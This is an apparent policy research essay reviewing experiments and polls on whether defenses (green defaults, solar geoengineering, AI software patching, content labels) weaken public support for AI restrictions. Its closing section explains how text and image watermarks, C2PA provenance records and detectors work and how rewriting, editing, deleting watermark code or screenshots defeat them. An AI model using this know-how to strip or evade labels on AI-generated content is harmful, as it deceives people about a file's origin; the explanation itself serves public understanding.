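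### Doing one's part

In another group of experiments, the easy remedy is something people do themselves. In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, Werfel (2017) had people in Japan fill in a checklist of their own energy-saving actions. Doing so reduced their support for higher carbon taxes, which Werfel attributes to a feeling that enough was already being done.

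A survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, reported in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, had a similar result. Owners who first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home supported national climate policy less. The effect on support for biodiversity policy was weaker, which fits the finding that a pension default did not reduce support for a carbon tax.

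In *Costly Distractions*, Hagmann, Liao and colleagues suggest that individual and systemic remedies compete for limited attention. In five experiments on climate, personal finance and health, people who had read about individual remedies proposed more of them and rated systemic remedies as less effective. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022), two members of that team, Chater and Loewenstein, urge researchers who study individual behavior to consider how their work affects larger reforms.

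Several other studies found no such effect. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed people in Iran and Australia different mixes of lifestyle changes and government policies. The mix did not significantly change their support for government policies or how much responsibility they assigned to the government. In the larger Australian experiment, with about 200 people in each group, the researchers would probably have detected an effect as large as the average in the carbon tax studies, but could easily have missed an effect half that size.

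Ghasemi and colleagues suggest that their results disagree with *Costly Distractions* because its participants had to write their own policy ideas before answering the main questions, which may have led them to copy the examples they had just seen. Another difference is that Ghasemi's participants rated remedies one by one and never had to choose between them. Rating each remedy separately may not tempt people to support only the easy one.

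Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that thinking about one's own green behavior rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. For support to fall, the policies had to seem to impose costs on individuals rather than on industry. Recalling past green actions at first lowered support for a carbon tax, but this effect disappeared and even reversed when people also thought about how those actions fitted their values.

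### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Most of these experiments asked for opinions that had no consequences for the participants. In the online carbon tax studies, people typically earned 50 cents for five minutes of work, and their answers didn't affect their energy bills. Some may have chosen less carefully than they would in a real vote, or favored the tax more readily because they would never have to pay it.

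The best test with real stakes is an experiment that Heeb, Kölbel and colleagues ran in the weeks before Switzerland's June 2023 referendum on a climate law, reported in *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023). They asked 2,051 people to invest 1,000 Swiss francs in one of two real funds, and told half of them that one was a climate fund. The researchers made the investment for ten participants picked at random. After choosing a fund, participants could donate money to the campaign for or against the law.

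With the label, 76 percent chose the climate fund, compared with 30 percent without it. But people who had this chance to invest for the climate did not support the law any less. They gave the campaign for the law an average of 35.1 francs, after subtracting gifts to the opposing side, compared with 31.2 francs in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The final version of the study, *Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026), adds a British replication with similar results. It rejects the idea that green investing reduces support for green policies and suggests that it slightly increases that support.

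This is strong evidence about green investing, but somewhat weaker evidence about defenses. People who pick a climate fund have acted on a belief that climate change matters and may want to vote consistently with it, whereas people who read that a company has patched hospital software haven't acted on any belief. The Swiss participants were also surveyed during a heavily advertised campaign, when many had probably made up their minds.

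It is also unclear how long any of these effects last. The carbon tax experiments measured support within minutes of describing the default. An effect that fades by the evening would not influence policy. But voters might hear about successful defenses every week for years, and a short survey could greatly underestimate the effect of that repeated exposure.

The experiments are also less informative about why support changes. The first claim assumes that defenses make misuse seem less dangerous, but the six carbon tax studies didn't test whether the default made climate change seem less dangerous. Other evidence is mixed. Ghasemi and colleagues cite one study suggesting that individual actions reduce worry about climate change, and another in which people who ate less red meat for environmental reasons became more concerned.

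### Would AI defenses have the same effect?

If these results apply to AI, a defense is most likely to weaken support for restrictions when it is cheap, addresses the same problem, appears to cover the whole industry, and sounds more effective than it is. Using AI to patch software could meet most of these conditions. For Project Glasswing, publishing the number of flaws repaired alongside the number found would be the nearest equivalent to telling people how little a green default achieves.

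The condition about addressing the same problem is somewhat reassuring. If people treat hacking and engineered pathogens as separately as they treat pensions and carbon emissions, better patching shouldn't weaken support for limits on models that could help make a pathogen. But hacking and engineered pathogens are much more alike than pensions and emissions, and news stories often describe both as AI risks. None of these experiments tested remedies for related but distinct problems.

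Voters also have less reason to look for an alternative to AI licensing than to a carbon tax, because the tax would raise their own bills, while the direct costs of licensing would fall on AI companies. The findings of Sparkman and colleagues suggest that this difference would make crowding out less likely. Study 1B is a reason for caution, since the default reduced support for the tax by about eight points whether or not the researchers stressed its costs.

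Restrictions on AI could also lose some support and remain popular. In a June 2026 poll, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. If defenses moved 15 percent of voters from required to voluntary review, as large a shift as in Study 1A, required review would still lead by 50 to 37. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also found a general preference for public rules over self-regulation across seven countries.

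Another weakness of the comparison with the carbon tax is that a green default also reduces emissions, which makes it a mild version of the strict policy. A defense against AI misuse is not a mild version of a restriction on AI. Climate engineering is a closer parallel because it would cool the planet without cutting emissions.

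## Experiments on whether climate engineering weakens support for cutting emissions

People can limit global warming by emitting less carbon dioxide. They could also cool the planet directly by reflecting slightly more sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Cutting emissions limits the source of the danger, much as restrictions on AI do, while reflecting sunlight would limit only the damage, as defenses against AI misuse do. Reflecting sunlight would be cheap compared with cutting emissions, but it wouldn't address some harms, such as ocean acidification, just as software patching doesn't protect against engineered pathogens.

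Critics have long feared that the prospect of climate engineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions. According to Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification*, continuing to discuss how to govern the technology could make it seem like a normal policy option, and research on it distracts from cutting emissions. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have tested whether this prospect weakens public support for cutting emissions.

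### What people do after reading about it

In the largest test, a big American environmental group let Merk and Wagner run Facebook ads under its name. Their paper, *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, describes three experiments in 2018 and 2019 that reached about 340,000 users. Each user saw one ad, either about cutting emissions or about climate engineering. The researchers counted how many people then "liked" the group's page or signed up for its newsletter.

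In the first experiment, ads that presented reflecting sunlight (solar geoengineering) as part of a "rational" or "sensible" climate policy drew about as many likes as matching ads about clean technology. Likes differed only for ads that called Republican climate policy the work of "madmen" and attacked "Big Oil". When these ads also mentioned solar geoengineering, likes rose by 0.61 percentage points among conservatives interested in the environment and fell by 0.74 points among similar liberals. Merk and Wagner attribute this to the original attack on oil companies, which had pleased liberals and put off conservatives.

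The newsletter experiment fits the paper's title less well. Among liberals, 2.06 percent signed up after seeing an ad about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89 to 1.32 percent after seeing one about climate engineering. Complacency probably didn't cause the drop, because the lowest figure came from an ad that told readers not to be distracted by solar geoengineering and to help cut emissions instead. An ad that described the technology as a way to avoid cutting emissions did slightly better, at 1.25 percent. The climate engineering ads were longer and introduced an unfamiliar idea, which alone may have put people off. When the researchers used the same messages to ask for likes, they found no consistent pattern.

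Likes and sign-ups are also crude measures of support for a policy. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, used several better measures and hid the purpose of their study. They had 2,284 Americans read short texts on three topics and paid them up to 30 pence for correct answers about the texts. One group read a text about reflecting sunlight, another read one about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third read nothing about climate. Participants could then give their earnings to charity and click on links to real petitions.

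| Outcome | Read about reflecting sunlight | Read about cutting emissions | Read nothing about climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a climate charity | 15.4% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| Clicked on a climate petition | 15.3% | 16.2% | 15.8% |
| Support for a carbon tax (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.81 | 3.80 |
| Intention to cut own emissions (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.45 | 3.29 |

Reading about reflecting sunlight had no statistically significant effect on any of these outcomes, compared with reading nothing about climate. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could also rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people who gave to the climate charity. But the study could have missed a fall of 4 points, which would have meant losing more than a quarter of the donors, since only about 15 percent of people gave.

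The last row of the table shows a possible effect that the main analysis did not test. People who read about reflecting sunlight were less inclined to cut their own emissions than people who read about cutting emissions. The gap of 0.2 points is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be pure chance, although anyone who makes enough comparisons will find a few gaps like this. The people who read about reflecting sunlight seem to have missed the encouragement in the other text rather than become complacent, since they were about as willing to cut emissions as people who read nothing. News about AI defenses could similarly reduce support for restrictions by displacing news about restrictions, even if nobody feels safer.

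For *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions* (2025), Antoan, Chiang and colleagues divided 2,509 Americans into four groups, which read about cutting emissions, reflecting sunlight, both, or neither. The text on reflecting sunlight covered risks as well as benefits. Participants then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel efficiency standards. None of the messages changed average support significantly. The group that read both messages supported the policies slightly more than the group that read neither, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

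Raimi and three colleagues, however, found in 2019 that some descriptions of climate engineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. SRM360, a website that covers the technology, reports in *Navigating Plan C* that the effect appeared when the text called it a "great solution" that left little else to do, but not when the text presented it as a risky complement to emissions cuts. Similarly, in Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action* (2024), Wagner said of his own experiments that extreme messages can produce moral hazard or its opposite, but that sensible descriptions produce neither.

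### When a drastic remedy makes the danger seem worse

Climate engineering could even increase support for cutting emissions. People who learn that scientists are seriously considering spraying sulfur compounds into the stratosphere may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought. They may also want to cut emissions so that nobody has to try it.

In a German experiment with more than 650 people, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2015), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, found that those who learned about aerosol injection spent more of their own money on offsetting carbon emissions. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, suggest that people disliked the idea so much that they would pay to stop policymakers from using it. Antoan and colleagues question the German finding because the main analysis adjusted for answers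 that participants gave after reading about the technology, which can bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

In their own study, reading about reflecting sunlight alarmed people but barely changed their support for the eight policies. Readers became more likely to agree that, without emissions cuts, the world might have to use "unproven technologies with harmful consequences" (a change of about 0.20 standard deviations). They also had less faith that technology would solve the problem on its own (about 0.14). Both changes were modest but clear. Among people who had started out with little concern about global warming, support for the policies appeared to rise by 0.12 standard deviations, though the difference from everyone else could be due to chance.

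The claim that defenses against AI misuse weaken support for restrictions assumes that people will support restrictions less if they come to see misuse as less dangerous. Here, people came to see the problem as harder, but their support for strict policies hardly changed. If changing people's beliefs about a problem affects their policy support this little, slight reassurance may not reduce support much either.

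In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) studied the alarm effect with money at stake. They had 120 students play 15 rounds of a game in groups of three, with new groups each round. In each round, players received 100 units and decided how much to invest in cutting emissions, which reduced everyone's losses. For some players, the last ten rounds had a second stage, in which anyone could use geoengineering for free to reduce the remaining losses. The highest level any player chose applied to the whole group, and too much geoengineering was harmful.

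During the first five rounds, both sets of players invested an average of about 48 units in emissions cuts. Over the next ten, players without geoengineering invested 32.6 and players with it invested 41.0. Cherry and colleagues think the players with geoengineering may have invested more because they feared how much of it others would use. Players differed in how much geoengineering suited them, and the one who wanted the most usually got their way, so groups ended up with about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best. Each player could limit this by investing more in emissions cuts beforehand. Novelty may also explain some of the difference, because investment in such games tends to fall from round to round, and the new geoengineering stage could have interrupted the decline.

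Most defenses against AI misuse would not frighten people in this way, because a country that patches its software does not endanger its neighbors. A more aggressive defense, such as AI systems that break into suspected attackers' computers, might well alarm people, who might then prefer tighter limits on AI. If ordinary defenses cause alarm, it is more likely to be because they reveal how many flaws needed fixing.

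### When policymakers expect others to slacken

Andrews and colleagues tested whether climate engineering makes people less willing to cut emissions and whether policymakers expect it to. They first published the results in 2022 in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*. Players met online in groups of five. Four were "citizens" with 100 tokens each, worth a cent apiece, and one was a "policymaker" with 60. A simulated disaster would wipe out all their tokens unless the citizens together paid 160 to prevent it.

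The policymaker couldn't contribute but could use geoengineering at no cost. Geoengineering either prevented the disaster completely or left the group no worse off. The policymaker knew its chance of success, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. Citizens knew these five possibilities and learned whether the policymaker had used geoengineering, but they had to decide how much to contribute without knowing which chance applied or whether it had worked.

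A citizen who pays a fair share of 40 tokens keeps 60 if the others pay too. A citizen who pays nothing and relies on geoengineering keeps 100 if it works, but its average chance of success is 50 percent, so that citizen can expect to keep only 50 on average. Citizens should therefore keep paying, and on average they paid the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering.

The citizens didn't slacken, though they had some reason to. Policymakers used geoengineering 99 percent of the time when its chance of success was highest but only 39 percent of the time when it was lowest, so its use was a sign that it would probably work. If the rate of use rose evenly between those figures, the average chance of success when a policymaker used it was about 59 percent. Relying on it was then worth 59 tokens, almost as much as the 60 from paying.

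A second experiment tested whether the first result depended on citizens knowing the possible chances of success. Half of the citizens were not told these chances, so they could be as optimistic as they liked, and a separate group played without any mention of geoengineering. Again there was no meaningful difference. Citizens paid about 50 tokens in every version, and those who had heard of geoengineering paid very slightly less.

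Using geoengineering could only help unless it led the citizens to pay less, which it did not. Yet 61 percent of policymakers withheld it when its chance of success was 10 percent. Andrews and colleagues call this fear of complacency "moral hazard anticipation". In their simulations, quoted by the economist Ron Baiman (2022) on a mailing list, it lowered the groups' chance of averting disaster.

This fear would plausibly matter most for weak remedies. Suppose citizens prevent the disaster 80 percent of the time without a remedy. Adding a remedy with a 10 percent chance of working raises that to 82 percent if they try just as hard, but a fall of slightly more than 2 points in their own success rate cancels the gain. If the remedy has a 50 percent chance, their success rate would have to fall by 20 points to cancel the gain. If it has a 90 percent chance, the group is better off with the remedy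 even if the citizens stop paying altogether.

Some policymakers may also have seen little point in a remedy that would probably fail, which would produce the same pattern. The policymakers in the game were ordinary people recruited online and playing for small sums, not officials with budgets and voters. Baiman points out that the result depends heavily on the game's setup, in which the remedy either works completely or does nothing, and can't backfire. The experiment is good evidence that the fear of moral hazard can do harm in principle, but it doesn't show how often that fear affects real governments.

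### Should supporters of restrictions keep quiet about defenses?

If good news about defenses weakens support for restrictions, people who want strict limits on AI might be tempted to play down defensive work, or even leave some of it undone. No prominent writer on AI policy recommends this. Guest and colleagues probably come closest when they suggest that Microsoft did some good by letting its Bing chatbot misbehave in public.

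The argument for silence about a defense is strongest where the defense is weak and the public is likely to overrate it, but telling people how weak it is would work at least as well. In one of the carbon tax experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, such a message preserved support for the tax without turning people against the green default. Where a defense is strong, silence could protect some support for restrictions, but some of that support should fall, because loosening the rules may be rational offsetting. In the earlier worked example, a government that underrated its defenses lost as much as one that overrated them by the same amount.

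If defenses aren't built, some attacks will succeed that could have been stopped. Building them quietly does less harm, but many defenses need publicity to work. Hospitals have to hear about an update before they can install it, and legislators are unlikely to fund disease surveillance if its supporters don't publicize its successes. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, such as how to exploit an unfixed flaw, but the purpose of that secrecy is to keep information from attackers, not to keep voters worried.

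Honesty also matters because voters can't weigh the costs of licensing against its benefits if the people who know most about the risk mislead them. An advocate caught doing so would lose credibility on the risks that remain, including those that defenses can't handle.

Silence about such technologies is hard to maintain in any case. According to Cherry and colleagues, scientists avoided research on reflecting sunlight for decades under what one writer called an unspoken "near-moratorium", but the public and entrepreneurs learned of the idea anyway. In 2022 the company Make Sunsets made a small, unauthorized attempt to reflect sunlight, and it now sells "cooling credits" to fund larger ones. AI companies have even more reason to advertise their defenses, so if more cautious people kept quiet, the public would hear about those defenses mainly from companies with products to sell.

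The engineer Douglas MacMartin, who studies climate engineering, joined a discussion that followed Geoengineering News' posting of the paper by Antoan and colleagues. He argued that refusing to research the technology for fear of moral hazard amounts to letting poor people die so that rich people will feel obliged to cut their emissions. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, replied that this argument again assumes public feeling drives emissions policy. He thinks the useful question is what kind of research to do, and under what conditions, rather than whether to do any.

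Wagner and Zizzamia suggest that opponents of climate engineering use it to draw attention to the underlying problem. Supporters of AI restrictions could do the same with defenses. When a company announces that it has found thousands of flaws, they can point out how many are still unfixed, and that patching won't stop anyone from using a model to work on a pathogen.

### Why green defaults had a larger effect

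The green energy default reduced support for a carbon tax by 8 to 19 points, while most of the climate engineering experiments found no reduction. One reason may be that most of those experiments only gave people information. Participants in the carbon tax studies had to decide on both policies, and some could pick the default instead of the tax. Someone who reads about reflecting sunlight and then rates a carbon tax can't choose the technology instead of the tax.

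That can't be the whole explanation, because players in Cherry and colleagues' game could choose geoengineering themselves and still invested more in cutting emissions. But they had to invest before they could use geoengineering. They also had reason to fear how others would use it, whereas a green default doesn't threaten anyone.

Governments could also introduce the default with existing technology, and participants had no particular reason to doubt that it would work, whereas reflecting sunlight is speculative and unfamiliar. In Antoan and colleagues' study, only about 20 percent of people who had not read about reflecting sunlight knew that some experts considered it promising. Balanced descriptions of it also include serious risks, while most participants in the carbon tax studies read nothing about how little the default would do.

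On most of these points, software patching is more like the green default. It already exists, seems harmless, and sounds effective. Climate engineering is closer to AI defense in structure, but the results from it may be too reassuring about the most familiar AI defenses. They are probably a better guide to defenses that are still speculative or people find unsettling.

### Companies and governments

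None of these experiments tested what companies or governments do. Antoan and colleagues conclude that worries about moral hazard should not discourage research, and Corry's main objection is that the experiments leave this out. He argues that elites will decide how climate engineering affects emissions, and that it could be used to justify slower cuts through political and economic routes that have little to do with public opinion. MacMartin agrees that surveys are a poor guide to policy, citing American gun control measures that large majorities support but legislators don't pass. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want.

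Wil Burns, who works on environmental policy, doubted in the mailing-list discussion of the Andrews study that policymakers who had decided to use climate engineering would describe it to the public as carefully as researchers do. The "great solution" result suggests that the description matters. An AI company that wants looser rules has the same incentive to oversell its defenses. Experiments that use balanced messages can't measure how the public would respond to a sales campaign.

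Economic models give some reason to expect governments to do less to cut emissions. In *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), reflecting sunlight lowers the best carbon tax, which raises emissions and slows the move to green energy. In the version of the model where the cooling is certain to continue, the lower tax is correct because each ton of carbon does less damage. The danger comes from setting the tax as if the cooling were certain to continue when it might stop.

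In November 2025, 29 experts estimated for SRM360's *Emissions survey* how much climate engineering would delay or speed up emissions cuts, and they disagreed even on the direction. Using the technology might not settle the matter because, as SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out, nobody could observe how fast emissions would have fallen without it. Similarly, adaptation to climate change has attracted growing attention for years, but nobody can tell whether it has slowed emissions cuts.

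## What opinion surveys show about support for AI restrictions

Experiments on carbon taxes and climate engineering can only suggest how people would react to defenses against AI misuse. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI directly, and one set of results at first seems to be good evidence that such defenses weaken support for restricting AI.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit, polled 1,007 likely US voters online. Given a choice between banning new data centers in their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was allowing data centers with "AI guardrails", 38 percent chose the ban. Respondents also preferred a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's to no regulation, by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to that ban, by 66 to 21 percent.

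### Ranking options and changing one's mind

The poll in the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, although the report treats the data center result as a change in opinion. A forced choice shows only which of two options a person prefers. The same voters on the same day might give a politician 57 percent against an unpopular opponent and 38 percent against a popular one.

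| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |
| No regulation | Mandatory standards | 8% | 78% |
| No local data centers | Data centers, no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| No local data centers | Data centers with guardrails | 38% | 47% |

A voter who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last will choose the ban when the alternative is no regulation and reject it when the alternative is standards, without becoming any less worried about AI. The full questionnaire, in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), doesn't indicate that these questions went to separate groups, so the same people seem to have answered all of them. If so, at least 42 percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over standards,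 and most of them probably saw the ban as a fallback.

How people rank policies matters in politics because a bill competes with the alternatives. The carbon tax lost support in much the same way when people could choose a green energy default instead. But the moderate option in this poll is a restriction rather than a defense, since it would force companies to build guardrails into their most advanced models, including guardrails against using AI to create bioweapons. The poll therefore shows a mild restriction drawing support away from a severe one, much as the modest industry programs studied by Malhotra and colleagues reduced demand for strict laws.

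A poll could test the first claim only if its moderate option placed no restrictions on AI companies and instead protected potential victims of AI misuse, for example by paying for hospitals to patch their software. None of the polls discussed here offered voters that choice.

The data center questions have two other problems. The version with guardrails also promised transparency rules and job protections such as retraining, so some people may have picked it for reasons unrelated to misuse. Opposition to data centers also seems to have little to do with opinions about AI in general. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026, while views of AI's effect on the country barely moved. People who used AI heavily opposed local data centers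 about as often as people who never used it.

### How far to trust the majorities

The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questions. Its report on the poll says that the central ones presented regulation with a counterargument. But the questions about standards, bans and no regulation mention bioweapons when describing the standards, and give no reason to prefer having none, such as slower innovation under standards. In 2023 the institute paid another pollster, YouGov, to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. This suggests that the people who answer the institute's polls are not unusual, but it doesn't test whether the wording affected the answers, because the wording was the same both times.

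Three questions in the same questionnaire, about federal testing or review, do include the critics' case. Clear majorities of between 59 and 71 percent still supported these policies, compared with the 78 percent who preferred standards to no regulation. The questions were about different policies, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

Other polls also find large majorities for regulating AI. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 81 percent of 1,690 adults thought the government should have the power to block the release of a risky AI system. The survey took place in late June, while the government's export order against Anthropic's models was in force. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October, 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI and 12 percent wanted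 less. Millman's *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports a similar majority, along with distrust of big technology companies among people in both parties.

People who want "more regulation" may not be thinking mainly of misuse, though. Of 13 areas in the Annenberg survey, people were most pessimistic about AI's effects on privacy and data security, children's safety online, and jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Software patching might ease some of the worry about data security, but neither patching nor vaccines would protect jobs. Much of the support for regulating AI might therefore remain even if defenses against misuse were very good.

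### Support since Project Glasswing

The Annenberg center ran one survey shortly before Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 and another from mid-June to mid-July. In both, 68 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. That share might have fallen if news of the project had reassured many people. In Navigator Research's polls, the share wanting more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026.

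These trends make it unlikely that defenses have caused a collapse in support, but a smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. News of Glasswing may have alarmed as many people as it reassured, and many others had probably never heard of it. Answers to the Annenberg question also depend on what the government has done lately, because someone who wants a fixed amount of regulation will stop answering "too little" once the government provides it. The summer survey had 1,320 respondents, so it could have missed a fall of three or four points.

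### Perceived risk and support for limits

The best evidence that people want fewer restrictions when they see less danger in AI is a strong correlation in a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults, which Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They measured perceived risk by how strongly people agreed with four statements, such as that AI is likely to cause human extinction or that it may harm people in the United States.

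After accounting for trust and personal characteristics, people who scored one point higher on the seven-point risk scale supported slowing AI about half a point more and banning some advanced kinds 0.6 points more. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans, where 4 is neutral. So even if perceived risk does determine support, a defense that lowered perceived risk by a full point would leave the average person slightly in favor of both.

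Perceived risk may not be the cause, however, because someone who dislikes AI for other reasons may both call it dangerous and want to ban it. None of the four statements mentions people misusing AI, so a defense against misuse might not affect the answers much.

Bullock and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI companies were less supportive of slowing AI, while people who trusted the government were more supportive of both slowing AI and bans. The effect of a defense on support for restrictions could therefore depend on who provides it. A successful patching program might weaken support if a company ran it, by improving the company's reputation, but strengthen support if a government agency ran it, by making regulators look competent. Companies would first have to overcome a lot of distrust, since only 9 percent of people in the Verasight survey believed that AI companies' proposals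 for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public.

People who feel more positive about AI may still want it regulated. In the Annenberg survey, 29 percent of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. But according to Navigator Research, even the heaviest users want more regulation.

Lundgren and Tallberg provide some evidence that people could come to see defenses as a substitute for restrictions. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals aimed at either safety or innovation, and put either governments or technology firms in charge. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for government over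 firms was only about a quarter as large. Brazilians slightly preferred firms to be in charge, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

If people care much more about being safe than about who keeps them safe, many might accept a defense instead of a restriction. But people in this experiment chose between two kinds of rule-maker, and "safety" could have meant either limiting AI or protecting people from it. As in the study by Bullock and colleagues, people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but this is again only a correlation.

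### What happens when people read good news

Experiments that change what people believe are better evidence about cause and effect. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) cites research in which support for regulation tended to rise when people learned of specific risks, such as the misuse of AI for surveillance. This doesn't show that support falls by as much when people hear that a risk has shrunk.

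In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested how people respond to good and bad news about AI, although the news concerned energy use, not misuse. The 2,142 American participants either read that AI saves energy, read that it uses a lot of energy, or read nothing. They then rated AI's effect on the environment and their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies, both on scales from −100 to 100.

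The good news improved people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points but lowered support for regulation by only 4. That drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), even on a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, although the abstract describes it as lower support. When the good news came from a journalist, support fell by 6 points, which was significant on the same test. The bad news worsened people's view of AI's environmental effect by 29 points and raised support for regulation by 5. In both directions, support moved only about a fifth as far as beliefs did. Average support without any news was 42, so people still clearly favored regulation after the good news.

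Bad news about energy also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, while good news had no clear effect on this view. If news about defenses works the same way, hearing about better patching might not make people less worried about engineered pathogens. But Brodeur and colleagues note that the good news in their study was mostly about saving energy in buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general, which may explain the difference.

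An experiment on labels comes closer to testing a visible defense. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people, with or without a label saying that AI had produced it. The label made people think the article was less accurate, but it did not raise or lower their general concern about online misinformation. However, one label on one article is very little exposure, and the study did not measure support for restricting AI.

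In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how safeguards affect support for an AI project. In 2024 they asked AI researchers and members of the US public to imagine working at a company whose largest model had feelings or other subjective experiences. Some people read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, some that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public's average support for the project was 0.25 with safeguards, −0.70 without them, and 0.04 when they weren't mentioned. Across both samples, support with safeguards did not differ significantly from support when they weren't mentioned.

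Learning that there was no protection therefore mattered much more than learning that there was some, perhaps because many people assume that companies take basic precautions. If the same is true of defenses against misuse, news of a missing defense could raise support for restrictions by more than news of a working one lowers it. But these safeguards protected the AI system rather than the public, and supporting one company's project is different from opposing a law.

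### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether learning about defenses against AI misuse changes people's support for restricting AI. The claim that defenses weaken this support rests partly on the idea that people who see less danger want fewer limits. Existing surveys make that idea plausible, though the effect in experiments looks small. They offer almost no evidence that people notice defenses or feel safer because of them.

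Surveys also can't show whether policy would follow public opinion. When the AI Policy Institute ran its poll, the federal government was relying on voluntary agreements with companies to test their models, although most voters preferred required review. If officials can go against a large majority, a fall of a few points in public support may not change what they do.

Researchers could directly test whether defenses weaken support for restrictions by randomly assigning people to read about a patching program, a vaccine stockpile or an unrelated topic, then asking how dangerous AI misuse is and whether the government should license powerful models. They could also let some participants choose between the defense and licensing, since the carbon tax studies suggest that having a choice matters. To see whether people relax more than the defense justifies, they could tell one group that it stops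 10 percent of attacks and another that it stops 80 percent. If support for licensing fell equally in both groups, people would not be adjusting to how much the defense reduces risk.

Such a study would need to be larger than most of these polls. It would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 65 to 60 percent.

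## Watermarks, content labels and the regulation of AI-generated media

Most defenses against AI misuse are easy to overlook, but labels on AI-generated pictures are meant to be seen. They were also among the first things AI companies promised governments. Policy on AI-generated media since 2023 is therefore a good place to check whether visible defenses weaken support for restrictions. If they do, we would expect governments to have accepted labels and then dropped plans to limit the tools that make fakes.

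Labels count as a defense because they make it harder for fakes to deceive people without limiting who can make them. But a label appears only if the company that made the tool, or the person who posts the picture, cooperates, which is a weakness that patched software doesn't have.

### How marks and detectors work, and what defeats them

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself. In a simple text watermark, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model favors one half. Anyone with the key can count the favored words. A 200-word passage by a human would contain about 100 of them, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 10,000 would reach 130 by chance. If a watermarked passage contains 130 and someone rewrites half the words, the count drops to about 115, which roughly one unmarked passage in 50 would reach by chance. A school that checked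 thousands of essays and flagged every one that reached 115 would falsely accuse many students.

Software can hide a watermark in an image's pixels. Heavy editing or running the image through a second AI model can weaken it. People can also use a model that adds no watermark. When Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, its code added a watermark by default, but anyone who downloaded the code could delete that step.

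A provenance record is information attached to a file about where it came from. The main standard is C2PA, which Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). The record lists details such as the tool, the author and later edits, and carries a cryptographic signature (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). Tampering with the record breaks the signature, so records are hard to forge. But they are very easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without the record, and platforms that don't support the standard may strip it. A missing record therefore doesn't prove anything about where a file came from.

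Detectors don't need anyone's cooperation. Most are machine learning models that look for faint traces left by image generators. They have trouble with generators they weren't trained on and with pictures altered to evade detection. When fakes are rare, many of the pictures that even a good detector flags will be real. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are AI-generated, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 2 percent of the real ones, or 198 pictures. About two thirds of the pictures it flags will be real.

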